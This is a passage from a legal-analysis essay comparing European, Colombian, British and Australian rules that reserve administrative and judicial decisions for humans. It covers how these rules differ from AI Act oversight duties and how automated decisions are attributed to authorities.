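- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents this, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to bring an administrative appeal, and the authority may not decide that appeal solely by algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.
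- The authority must control the processing well enough to explain in detail, and in an intelligible form, how it applied to the person.

The Council also concluded from the last safeguard that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the control and validation of whoever is responsible for the processing.

This clearly excludes a system that keeps learning from new cases and changes its own criteria. It is less clear whether it also excludes a model that an authority trains once and then freezes. Such a model does not revise its rules while in use, but no official defined those rules in advance. The duty to explain may matter more here, because an authority that cannot say how a neural network reached a refusal would breach that duty even if the network never changes.

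In France, as in Austria, an authority can fully automate its first decision, but a citizen who appeals gets a new decision that does not come from the algorithm alone. Authorities in both countries must therefore still have officials ready to decide cases again.

### Courts

Legislatures have reserved judicial decisions more widely. Article 15 of the Italian law reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. This covers the steps of judging as well as the result. A judge could use AI to find precedents or summarise a long file, but could not let a model determine which witness was credible, even if the judge then wrote the judgment personally.

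The AI Act comes closest to a reserve of this kind in recital 61, which says that AI tools may support judges but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals explain why a law exists and help courts interpret its articles, but the EU Court of Justice has long held that they have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from the articles.

No article of the Act repeats the recital's sentence. The articles only place systems that assist judges under the duty of oversight, which Gallone considers enough to establish a reserve of humanity. Based on the recital, a regulator could reasonably conclude that effective oversight of a system for judges requires a judge to examine every proposed result. But the recital cannot turn a duty about product design into a rule that invalidates a judgment.

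Gallone also recognises that the European rule covers only the decision itself, not ancillary work such as managing case lists or removing names from judgments. The Act also does not require any court to use AI. Each member state can choose whether to allow it, and could allow it for legal research but not for assessing evidence.

In 2018 the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted a non-binding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Under its fifth principle, judges and other professionals must be able to review the data behind a result and must not be bound by that result. Under the charter, courts should also tell parties about any prior processing by AI and let them object, so that a court hears the case directly. This right to object works much like the one Austria has now given to recipients of administrative decisions.

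Spain has detailed rules separating automation from support. Article 56 of Royal Decree-law 6/2023 lets the justice system automate procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Examples include numbering pages, issuing copies, archiving a case when the procedural conditions exist, and declaring a ruling final. Even a court can therefore fully automate a step with legal consequences, such as declaring a ruling final, if the law leaves nothing to interpret.

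Article 57 covers drafts that a system produces, possibly by algorithm, as a basis or support for a ruling. A draft becomes a ruling only when the competent judge, prosecutor or court lawyer validates the final text under their own responsibility and identifies themselves or signs as the law requires. The system may generate a draft only when its user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it.

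These conditions protect the judge's freedom better than a bare requirement to sign, because a judge who never asks for a draft does not have to begin by rejecting one. But "validate" is weaker than "decide", so a judge could open the draft, find no obvious mistake and sign without forming a view of the evidence. The Spanish article, unlike the Italian one, does not list the mental steps that belong to the judge.

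In Colombia, the reserve came from the Constitutional Court's ruling T-323 of 2024, which reviewed a case about medical costs for an autistic child. A judge in Cartagena had asked ChatGPT about the legal questions and included its answers in his judgment. The Court found that this did not violate the right to due process, because the judge had used the tool after deciding the case and working out his reasons. But it held that AI may not replace human reasoning in judging. It also required transparency and careful checking, and ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidance.

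Under the Court's reasoning, it matters whether the judge decides before or after consulting a model. A judge who decides first and then asks a model to improve the wording has made the decision, but this is harder to say of a judge who asks first and finds the model's answer convincing. The order is difficult to prove, since the judge is the best witness to it and the judgment looks the same in both cases.

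France has limited courts' use of automated data processing since 1978. Under the current rule, when a decision involves assessing a person's behaviour, the court may not base it on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A score that predicts whether a defendant is likely to reoffend is an obvious example of such processing.

The same provision generally prohibits other decisions with legal effects only if they are based *solely* on automated processing. The rule for courts omits that word, so it comes close to a reserve in the strict sense, which excludes the tool even if a person decides. But the rule is narrow. It would not prevent a French judge from using AI to calculate damages or search for precedents, because neither task evaluates anyone's personality.

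### Can a country go further than the AI Act?

National reserves often cover systems that the AI Act leaves almost unregulated. This raises a question for EU members, because a national law that conflicts with an EU regulation must give way. Gallone examined it in June 2025, shortly before Italy passed Law 132, and concluded that states do have room to legislate. He first set out the indications against his own view:

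- The AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and normally needs no national law to implement it.
- Its ambition is general. It tries to regulate AI across all sectors, with few exclusions.
- It expressly allows national rules in some places, for example on real-time biometric identification. One could infer that states may not add rules elsewhere.
- Extra national burdens, which EU lawyers call gold-plating, can make the law uncertain and weaken the primacy of EU law.

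Recital 1 of the Act makes the inference from silence harder to dismiss. It describes the regulation as preventing member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the regulation explicitly authorises it. A rule forbidding authorities to let AI decide alone looks like such a restriction on use.

Gallone begins with the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which allows the EU to bring national laws closer together for the sake of the internal market without necessarily making them identical. He argues that the Act mostly treats AI as a product that should circulate freely and says comparatively little about how an authority may use it, so its rules on use are not exhaustive. He admits that the boundary between regulating the product and regulating its use is blurred, and that the Act's first article does mention use.

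He also points out that the EU has only the powers that the treaties give it, which include no general power over administrative procedure. He thinks it would be a stretch for a market measure to take over that whole field whenever an office uses AI. This is his best argument, because a rule about who signs a refusal belongs to the same body of law as rules on hearings and giving reasons, which member states ordinarily write for themselves. An Italian office must give an official the final decision, but it can still buy the same software as a Portuguese one.

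Gallone also argues, less convincingly, that the Act binds authorities only when they act in fields that EU law governs. He infers this from the Act's exclusion of areas outside the scope of EU law. But Annex III expressly covers courts and public assistance, much of which member states run under their own laws. If the Act excluded purely national administration, a good part of that list would have little effect.

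Gallone sees a national law that extends safeguards to unlisted systems as voluntary alignment with the EU's approach rather than gold-plating. One objection is that the EU legislature chose which systems to call high-risk and may have wanted to leave the others free of such limits. He accepts that the answer depends on the Act's ultimate purpose. Extra limits frustrate that purpose if the Act is mainly meant to promote AI, but not if it sets a minimum level of protection for fundamental rights. He expects national courts and the Court of Justice to settle the matter together.

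The GDPR further supports his argument, because one of the exceptions to Article 22 can depend on a national law that authorises full automation. A state that declines to pass such a law does not obviously restrict anything that EU law had allowed. This point does not apply to decisions about companies or to uses that fall under another exception, but it covers much of what welfare and licensing offices do.

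Gallone advised Italy to make precise changes to its existing act on administrative procedure and avoid a broad law that might duplicate the European one. Parliament chose the broad law. It tried to reduce the risk of duplication by requiring courts to interpret the law in conformity with the AI Act and by stating that the law creates no new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the Act. A software company might use the second provision to challenge Article 14 of the Italian law, arguing that a duty to keep a person in charge is a new obligation. The natural reply is that Article 14 binds the deciding authority and leaves the system's design to EU law.

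If the Court of Justice disagreed, the dispute would probably continue. Gallone, who derives the reserve of humanity from the Italian constitution, suggests that Italian courts might then challenge the Act's validity under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, or refuse to apply it where it conflicted with supreme constitutional principles. Judging by the text of Law 132, the Italian parliament could repeal the reserve by ordinary statute, but in Gallone's view the constitutional rule would remain.

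### The main rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | What the person must do | Can a statute lift the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Discretion, margin of assessment, or no legal permission to automate | Decide | Yes, and special statutes already depart from it |
| Catalonia, Article 44.2 | Act not programmable on objective criteria | Decide | Yes |
| Spain, Digital Rights Charter | Discretion | Decide | Not binding, and allows exceptions by legal rule |
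| Austria, 2026 reform | Matter not on an authority's list, or a timely objection | Approve the decision, or make a new one | Yes, and a regulation can extend the list |
| Canada, Directive | Impact level III or IV | Make the final decision | Yes, and the Treasury Board can also amend it |
| Italy, Article 14 | Use of AI in administration | Decide and take sole responsibility | Yes on its face; no, on Gallone's constitutional view |
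| France, 2018-765 DC | Self-revising algorithm, sensitive data, secrecy or appeal | Keep the algorithm from being the sole basis | A new statute would face constitutional review |
| Italy, Article 15 | Judicial decision | Decide on law, facts, evidence and ruling | Yes on its face, within the constitution |
| AI Act, recital 61 | Judicial decision | Keep final decision-making human | Not binding by itself |
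| Spain, Articles 56 and 57 | Judicial step that needs legal interpretation | Validate the final text | Yes, within the constitution |
| Colombia, T-323 | Judicial decision | Reason and decide without being replaced | No, because it rests on constitutional due process |
| France, rule for courts | Assessment of a person's behaviour | Decide without basing the ruling on a personality evaluation by computer | Yes, within constitutional and EU limits |

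## Why can a supervised system still fail a requirement of human decision?

An office can meet its duty of oversight and still violate a reserve of humanity, because the two differ in what they apply to, what happens if the person does nothing, what the person must form a view on, who must give reasons, and who has the legal power to decide.

A supervised system can still fail a requirement of human decision because oversight applies to the system as a whole, while a reserve applies to each individual act, such as the refusal of one person's housing benefit. An overseer who finds that a welfare program misreads the income of self-employed people can get it corrected for thousands of files without opening most of them. A single wrong refusal does not show that oversight was poor, but the office breaks the reserve if it issues even one refusal that no official decided.

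Suppose everyone who works with the program falls ill for a week. If the office has only overseers, the program goes on paying and refusing claims. The office may well be breaching its duty of oversight, but the decisions still take effect. Under a reserve of humanity, the claims pile up, because there is no decision until an official makes one. This is not always better for claimants, since someone waiting for rent money might prefer a quick answer from a computer.

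An overseer must judge whether the system works by looking at error rates, unusual patterns and the effects of updates. An official who decides a claim must judge what the law gives this claimant, or what the claimant deserves if the law leaves a choice. Some of the information the official needs can come from the claimant, and an overseer might know the program's error rate without knowing what any claimant said. Ponce Solé points out that when Spanish law requires a hearing, someone has to consider what the affected person said. He concludes that an authority cannot fully automate even a bound power if the procedure includes a hearing.

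Overseers and decision-makers also have different duties to give reasons. When certain high-risk systems contribute to a decision against someone, Article 86 of the AI Act lets that person ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The overseer does not have to explain why they let a particular output stand. An official who makes the decision must be able to give the facts, the legal rule and, for a discretionary power, the considerations behind the choice. Ponce Solé thinks that explaining how a system works cannot replace these reasons. A claimant can check and dispute "You earned more than the limit in March", whereas "Your score was 80, mainly because your income varied" only describes a calculation.

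Finally, the authority an overseer needs over the system is different from the legal power to decide a case. An engineer might be able to stop the welfare program but have no power to grant a claim. If the program refuses a claim, the law may still attribute the refusal to the office, but no official has used the power to refuse.

### An office with 10,000 files a month

A hypothetical benefits office handles 10,000 files a month with a high-risk AI system, in a country that reserves every decision on this benefit for an official. The system holds back 300 doubtful files for officials to decide. The same officials oversee the system by checking 200 other files, a random 2% sample of the month's work, after the decisions have gone out. They can override any result and stop the system at any time.

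If each file takes 12 minutes, the 500 files take 100 hours. One officer with 125 hours a month for casework could handle them all and have 25 hours left to monitor the program. The other 9,500 decisions take effect without a person seeing them.

This could be quite good oversight. Suppose the program wrongly decides 3% of the 9,700 files it does not hold. The sample would contain about six errors, and the chance that it contained none would be well below 1%, so the office would almost certainly discover the problem. But about 285 people outside the sample would also have received wrong decisions that month. Rarer faults are harder to find. If a fault affected only ten of the 9,700 files, the sample would miss all ten in about four months out of five.

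Even if the program never made a mistake, the office would violate the reserve of humanity, because officials decided only the 300 files that the program held. They saw the 200 sampled files after the program had decided them, and they never saw the other 9,500.

To comply, officials would have to consider all 10,000 files. At 12 minutes each, that takes 2,000 hours, or 16 officers working 125 hours each. The office might instead give the whole job to one officer, who would approve or reject each result on a screen. No result would take effect without that officer's approval, but in 125 hours the officer would have only 45 seconds per file, which is enough time to read the program's answer but not the file. Under the tests for real involvement, this review would probably count as nominal. The officer would also have no time to study the program's errors, so the office might fail both duties.

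The sixteen officers do not automatically provide oversight either. At an error rate of 3%, each would see about 19 errors in their 625 files and could correct them one by one. If nobody collected these corrections, the office might not notice that most of the errors had the same cause.

| Arrangement | Hours a month | Duty of oversight | Reserve of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials decide 300 held files, sample 200 others and monitor the program | Up to 125 | Probably met | Met for only 300 files |
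| Sixteen officers decide every file, and someone monitors the program | 2,000 plus monitoring | Probably met | Met |
| Sixteen officers decide every file, and nobody monitors the program | 2,000 | Not met | Met |
| One officer approves every file in 45 seconds | 125 | Doubtful | Probably not met |

A better program can reduce the cost of oversight. Ponce Solé proposes adapting the American judge Learned Hand's negligence formula to determine how much care a public authority owes when it supervises AI. The authority should spend at least *p* × *D*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *D* is its gravity.

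Suppose a wrong decision costs a claimant €600 and an officer costs €40 an hour, so reading a file for 12 minutes costs €8. At a 3% error rate, the expected harm is €18 per file, and the formula supports reading every file. At 1%, the expected harm is €6, and the office could choose a cheaper check. The formula leaves out how many errors a check would catch, which an office would also need to know. The reserve requires an official to decide each file at either error rate.

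### A judge with an unmonitored tool

A person can also decide every case without anyone overseeing the system. Suppose that in 2028 a European court starts using a new AI tool that summarises evidence. Annex III covers tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, so the court has the duties of a deployer. A judge reads the whole file, hears the witnesses, looks at the summary and writes a judgment based on her own view of the evidence. But the court has assigned nobody to monitor the tool, and nobody has noticed that, since its last update, it has left out witnesses who spoke through an interpreter.

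The judge has decided the case, as Article 15 of the Italian law requires, but the court has still breached its duty of oversight. The fault did no harm here because she had heard the witnesses herself, but a colleague who relied more on the summary might miss something important.

A court can examine a judge's decision without settling whether the tool the judge used is reliable. Ponce Solé discusses an American example, *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The court that sentenced Eric Loomis had considered a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a 137-question interview and data on the defendant's criminal record and circumstances. The Supreme Court found that the sentencing court had used its discretion properly, because the score was one factor among others and did not replace the judge's own weighing of the case.

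That reasoning is close to what a reserve of humanity requires, but it leaves open whether COMPAS treats groups of defendants fairly. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) recounts a report by the news outlet ProPublica that the program systematically gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants. The developer disputed ProPublica's analysis. A judge could not settle that dispute by thinking carefully about one defendant, because the pattern appears only in a comparison of many defendants.

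### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), puts both duties in a single article. It covers people who get work through apps, such as couriers and drivers.

Most of Article 10 concerns oversight. Platforms must oversee how decisions that automated systems take or support affect workers, and evaluate those effects at least every two years with the involvement of workers' representatives. They must employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects these overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system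 or no longer using it.

Article 10(5) then adds a reserve by requiring that a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's contract or account, or any other equally detrimental decision, "shall be taken by a human being". In its summary, EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety and health at work, likewise treats the right to override automated decisions as part of oversight. Article 10(5) would add nothing if that right were enough to make every automated decision a human one, because the people overseeing the system would already have it.

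A platform may let software offer a courier a delivery and set the price, as long as people oversee the software and evaluate its effects, but it may not let the software close the courier's account, however good the oversight is. The heading of the whole article, "Human oversight", does not change what the platform must do, although it could suggest that the legislature saw Article 10(5) as a form of oversight too.

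A refusal to pay for completed work is one of the harder cases between those two. Article 11 requires written reasons for such a refusal, but Article 10(5) does not mention it. A platform could argue that software may therefore refuse a payment. A courier who has lost a week's pay could reply that this is as detrimental as a short suspension, and the words "equivalent detriment" give that reply some support.

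The reserve also covers more people than the right to reasons in Article 11 does. Both apply to many self-employed workers, but Article 11 excludes those who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. A self-employed driver in that group has no right under Article 11 to written reasons or a review, but a person must still make any decision to suspend the driver's account.

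Workers covered by Article 11 can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Review is useful, but it comes after the worker has lost access to the app. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. A driver cleared after two weeks has still lost two weeks' earnings, unless the platform pays compensation.

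Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms may use software alone to remove a post, but they must involve qualified staff when the user complains. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, notes that requiring human review implies that everything before the review may be automated. It argues that lawmakers should work out where in a process a person is needed, and why. The Platform Work Directive requires a person to make the decision to close a worker's account on a work app, and also gives most workers a right to have that decision reviewed.

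The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under the GDPR for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The authority examined Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

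Article 10(5) is clearer than Verdier's statement, in which "review" might mean only checking a decision the software has already made. But the article does not say how much the person must read or how long they must spend. A platform could formally comply by having an employee close one account every 45 seconds.

Most workers cannot yet rely on the new rule. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. The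 day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU Court of Justice can fine countries that are late. Until a country transposes the directive, a courier there generally cannot enforce Article 10(5) against a private company, because a directive binds governments. The courier can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly but has more exceptions.

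The directive also limits the amount of human work by reserving only harmful decisions. If officials at the imaginary benefits office had to decide only its refusals, and it refused 2,000 of its 10,000 claims, they would need 400 hours a month, the work of a little over three officers, instead of 2,000 hours. The program could grant the other 8,000 claims by itself under ordinary oversight.

### Biometric matches

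When police use remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires human oversight and also limits the decisions that can be based on the results. Article 5(3), which the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, covers live systems, such as cameras used to search a crowd for a wanted person. It prohibits any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person and is "based solely on the output" of such a system. Article 26(10) applies a similar rule to police decisions when the system searches recorded material (European Union, 2024).

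Suppose police run footage of a robbery through a face-recognition system and it names a man. Two officers separately compare the images and confirm the match, as the Act's oversight article requires unless an exception applies. The police must still decide whether to arrest him. He may have been in hospital that day or have an identical twin.

Two officers who confirm a match have confirmed only the system's output, that two faces look alike. Reading Article 26(10) as requiring some further ground for the arrest would give better protection to a man who happens to resemble a robber. The police could argue instead that an arrest no longer rests solely on the system's output once two officers have confirmed the match. Article 26(10) would then add very little wherever the two-person check applies, though it would still have a purpose where national or EU law has exempted the police from that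 check.

Neither rule is a complete reserve of humanity, because each prohibits reliance on one output alone but doesn't require a person to decide. For example, a program could combine a face match with the location of a suspect's phone and automatically ban him from a railway station. The ban would rest on two kinds of data, so it might comply with Article 26(10) even though no person had considered his case. Other law, including the EU's data-protection rules for police, might still prohibit it. The Platform Work Directive avoids this gap by requiring a human being to take the decision, whatever it is based on.

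The two duties also start at different times. The AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which includes the rules on live identification, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. The European Parliament and Council postponed the oversight duty for biometric systems to 2 December 2027. During the 34 months between those dates, police who may lawfully use live recognition cannot base an adverse decision solely on a match, but Article 14 does not yet require anyone to oversee the system. Article 26(10) also starts in December 2027 because it is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

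### Does leaving an output alone count as deciding?

The head of the benefits office might object that the overseers have in effect decided all 10,000 files. They can override any result at any time, so each result stands only because they let it, and people can decide things by doing nothing.

People can decide by doing nothing. When Stanislav Petrov did nothing about the missile alarm in 1983, he made one of the more important decisions of the Cold War. But he knew about that particular alarm, understood what was at stake, considered whether it was real and had a chance to act. The overseers know nothing about the 9,500 files they never opened.

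The objection can succeed if an office arranges its work differently. Suppose that a program lists 20 proposed refusals at nine each morning and sends them at four in the afternoon unless an officer withdraws them. The officer, who has the legal power to decide these claims, spends four hours reading the files, withdraws two refusals and deliberately lets the other 18 go out. She has decided those 18 claims just as much as if she had signed the refusals.

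Now suppose she is away the next day. The program sends 20 more refusals, and she has decided none of them. The two days may look much the same in the office's records, so a claimant who asks whether an official made the decision may not get a reliable answer. The office could solve this by having the program send nothing until she acts. Some laws require a positive act anyway. Under the Spanish rule on draft rulings, for example, a judge has to validate the text, so silence would not be enough even if the judge had read every page.

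In the benefits office, the overseer can override any result, but she does not have time to find every result that needs overriding. At 12 minutes a file, she can properly consider 625 files in her 125 hours a month. She can choose which 625, but she cannot consider the other 9,375. It is misleading to say that she let those results stand, because she had no time to find out which ones she should have stopped.

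Having the power to override a decision is not the same as making it. Otherwise, a minister who can overturn an official's decisions would be making every one of them, even in cases the minister has never heard of. An overseer can still be responsible for a wrong refusal without having decided it, just as we might blame a lifeguard who fell asleep while someone drowned, even though the lifeguard did not decide that the swimmer should drown.

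Accepting the objection would also make a reserve easy to satisfy, since an office would need only a stop button and someone allowed to press it. Koulu warned in 2020 that rules based on false beliefs about the strengths of human control may fail to protect people from automated legal decisions.

The head of the office could instead say that she decided all the claims together when she approved the program. This argument is more persuasive for bound powers, where the law fixes the result, because there may be little left for an official to decide in each case if nobody disputes the facts. That is a reason not to reserve such decisions for humans, as Ponce Solé generally recommends, but it does not satisfy a reserve that a legislature has already enacted.

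When a power is discretionary, an office that approves a program makes the choice before it knows anything about the people affected. Ponce Solé sees this as a problem with preprogrammed rules and calls it by the English legal term, the "fettering" of discretion. If the law lets an official waive a repayment in cases of hardship, the official must be able to respond to forms of hardship that nobody foresaw when the office approved the program.

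## Whose decision is it when a machine produces it?

If a benefits office's program refuses a claim that no official has read, the claimant still needs to know whose decision it is. The rules of attribution determine this, and usually also which body pays if the refusal was wrong.

### Acts without an official

A ministry cannot read a file or sign a permit, so lawyers need a reason to treat an official's act as the ministry's. Continental lawyers, influenced by the nineteenth-century German jurist Otto von Gierke, generally prefer to call the official an organ of the ministry, so that there is only one actor in law and the official's act is the ministry's own. The alternative is to say that the official represents the ministry, as a solicitor represents a client, which would leave two legal persons, one acting for the other.

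In de Belvis's volume, Rossa defines this mechanism as covering acts that are materially "or psychologically" traceable to a natural person. If a program issues a refusal overnight, there is no such act to attribute. Lawyers can look for an earlier human act, such as approving the program, or a later one, such as signing the result. Alternatively, a statute can attribute the refusal directly.

Carullo (2021), in *Decisione amministrativa e intelligenza artificiale*, relies mainly on the later act by which the competent official or body adopts the computer's output. He argues that this adoption makes the decision the authority's in the usual way. He considers the objection that an outside company that writes the program's rules has in substance taken over a public function. He answers that programs with fixed rules suit only bound powers and exactly measurable technical assessments. In those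 cases the law already determines the right result, so it matters little who or what works it out, and a court can easily check it.

Carullo finds machine learning harder, because the system derives its own rules from examples. He compares its output to administrative precedent, since a system trained on an authority's past decisions applies them to new cases. He would attribute the result to the authority if the authority fully controls the training data and source code. Carullo thinks that if the competent official then signs, it makes little difference whether that official contributed anything constructive.

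This account of attribution is convincing, and it means that an official can make a decision the authority's own by signing it unread. Carullo's condition about training data is less convincing, because an office that uses a commercial language model usually controls neither the data nor the code. Under his test, the office's refusals might not be attributable to it, and claimants would have nobody to challenge just when the office had been most careless. It would be better to make control of the data a condition of using the system lawfully, and to attribute refusals to the office whether or not it meets that condition.

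An Italian court attributed AI output to a lawyer on similar grounds. Rossa describes an October 2025 judgment by the regional administrative court in Milan on a challenge by a school pupil who had not been allowed to move up a year. The pupil's lawyer had cited cases about planning permission and reception centres, and admitted finding them with an AI tool. The court held that whoever signs a court document is responsible for it, whether they wrote it themselves or used assistants or AI. The lawyer had to answer for the citations because he had signed without checking them, and the court sent the judgment to his professional body.

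### Spain names the body in advance

Spain attributes automated acts by statute. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 defines them as acts without direct staff involvement. The authority must name beforehand the body or bodies that will define the system's specifications, program it, maintain it, supervise it, control its quality and, where appropriate, audit the system and its source code. It must also indicate which body counts as responsible if somebody challenges the act.

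Suppose a regional IT agency runs a program that decides applications for school-meal subsidies, and the region has named its education department as the body responsible for challenges. The program refuses a parent's application. The agency supervises the system and the department answers for the refusal, but no employee made the decision. If one had, the refusal would fall outside Article 41's definition.

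An authority can automate a whole procedure in this way or only some of its acts, according to a text on social security in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2024). For example, an official might decide whether a family qualifies while a program calculates the amount and issues the payment order. Whether a person made the decision has to be determined separately for each act, even though the family might receive a single letter.

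The rules on signatures also focus on the institution. The BOE (2023) links Article 41 to the signature systems in Article 42, which include the public body's electronic seal. It also cites another statute, Law 39/2015, which requires an electronic decision to guarantee the identity of the competent body. A parent can therefore verify that the refusal came from the education department without learning whether anyone there saw it. Under OCEX's *Guía de auditoría de determinados procesos automatizados*, a guide by Spain's regional public auditors, an automated act with a legal basis and an electronic signature or seal is a valid administrative act.

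None of this is necessary when an official makes the decision with the help of software, because the official's act already belongs to the authority. Article 41 has to name a responsible body because there may be no official's act when a machine produces the decision.

### The Italian teachers

Italian judges had to work out a similar rule largely for themselves. After a school reform in 2015, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign large numbers of teachers to posts across the country. Many teachers got posts far from home, while colleagues with lower rankings got the posts those teachers had wanted. The teachers went to court, and the judges disagreed about how much of the work a computer should be allowed to do.

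The regional administrative court for Lazio, TAR Lazio, took the strictest position in judgment 9224 of September 2018. It held that an authority could not hand a procedure over to an impersonal mechanism unable to evaluate individual cases, however complicated the procedure was or however many people it affected. Computers could assist officials, but even a perfect computer procedure could not replace an official's inquiry and judgment.

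TAR Lazio also doubted that the algorithm's work was administrative activity, because it understood activity as the product of human action. On that view, a decision can be attributed to the ministry only if an official made it, which comes close to a reserve of humanity for every teacher's assignment.

The Council of State, which hears appeals from the regional courts, was much more favourable to automation in judgment 2270 of April 2019. It saw clear benefits in automating standardised procedures that involve many applications, objective data and no discretion. Carullo quotes it calling the algorithm's technical rule a general administrative rule that people make and the machine only applies, "even if exclusively". The human act was therefore writing the rule, and the authority had to exercise any discretion at that stage because the software could not do so later.

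The teachers still won, because it was impossible to understand how the algorithm had assigned the posts. The Council wanted the public authority to test and update the algorithm, and judges to be able to examine the rule and its application. It did not require an official to have considered each teacher.

In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council set two conditions for using algorithms. People must be able to know in advance which procedure and criteria the authority will apply. The decision must also be attributable to the body that holds the power, and that body must be able to verify that the algorithm's choice and results are logical and lawful. The Council saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to bound powers. It treated algorithms as tools within an administrative procedure, subject to the usual controls.

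In its second condition, the Council required that a decision be attributed to a body able to verify it. A statute can attribute a decision to a ministry that lacks this ability, but under this condition the ministry could not accept formal responsibility for results it had no means of checking, even if an outside expert could verify them.

Judgment 881 of February 2020 repeated the non-exclusivity principle, which the Council had already drawn from Article 22 of the GDPR, and its formula "control, validate or refute". Administrative courts have continued along these lines, and Rossa cites a 2025 Council of State judgment. The legislature copied the formula almost word for word into Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code.

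The Council's judgments are best read as requiring a human check. Controlling, validating and refuting are alternatives, and an official can control a process without forming a view on what a particular teacher deserves. The wording of judgment 8472 supports this reading, because a body that must be able to verify results has not necessarily verified each one.

A court could also read the formula more strictly and require some human act in every case, because the formula places the human contribution in the decision-making process and Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals. The hypothetical benefits office would fail this stricter test, though it might comply on the looser reading because its officials could refute any of the 9,500 results they never opened. Even on the stricter reading, an official could satisfy the formula by validating a result, which may take less thought than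 deciding the claim. Law 132 of 2025 requires more when an authority uses AI.

### Deeming rules in Britain and Australia

In English law, the nearest equivalent of the organ theory comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1943. An official had signed a wartime order requisitioning a food company's factory. The company argued that the commissioners who held the power had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that ministers have too many functions to perform them all personally, so responsible officials exercise those powers under the minister's authority. Constitutionally, the official's decision is the minister's, and the minister answers for it to Parliament.

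The *Carltona* rule depends on an official having acted, so it does not clearly cover a computer. Parliament dealt with this problem for social security in section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, which allows the Secretary of State's decisions to be made by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section also covers computers run by people who provide services to the minister, if those people may make the decision themselves.

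The officer is responsible for the computer's operation, which is a form of oversight, but the section does not require the officer to see the claim. The section applies to "any decision" under the listed laws, with no exception for discretionary ones, and later amendments have extended it to newer benefits such as universal credit. Because the decision still falls to the Secretary of State, a claimant can challenge it as the minister's.

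Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 attributes the decision more explicitly. Parliament added the section in 2001, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). It allows the Secretary, the social security department's most senior official, to arrange for computer programs "under the Secretary's control" to be used for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021) quotes this wording. The next subsection, the deeming rule, treats a decision made by the program as one made by the Secretary.

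This legal fiction is useful to citizens. The Department of Social Services' *8.3.2 Decisions*, a guide to paid parental leave, explains that the law treats a computer's decision as a decision by Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. A parent can therefore seek a review if Centrelink's decisions of that kind are reviewable. Without the rule, the agency might argue that no one whose decisions can be legally challenged had made a decision.

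Some Australian deeming rules also let the person deemed to have made a computer's decision replace it. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII) treats the person responsible for a computer arrangement as having taken the program's administrative action, and that person may then substitute a new decision. A person has actually made the substituted decision, but if the responsible person never looks at the case, the human decision remains a legal fiction.

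This can complicate appeals. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) advises agencies that want new legislation to consider whether people can seek a review of the substituted decision. It also advises them to consider laws that require an official to review another official's decision personally. For example, if the program's decision already counts as the Secretary's, a law might leave it unclear whether the Secretary's correction is a first decision or a review.

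Under the same guidance, a system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legal authority, and the law must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, although the list of suitable nominees includes legal entities, which are not natural persons. The nominee answers for the decision but need not have considered it. A nominee may head an agency that makes millions of decisions a year and could not be expected to consider each one.

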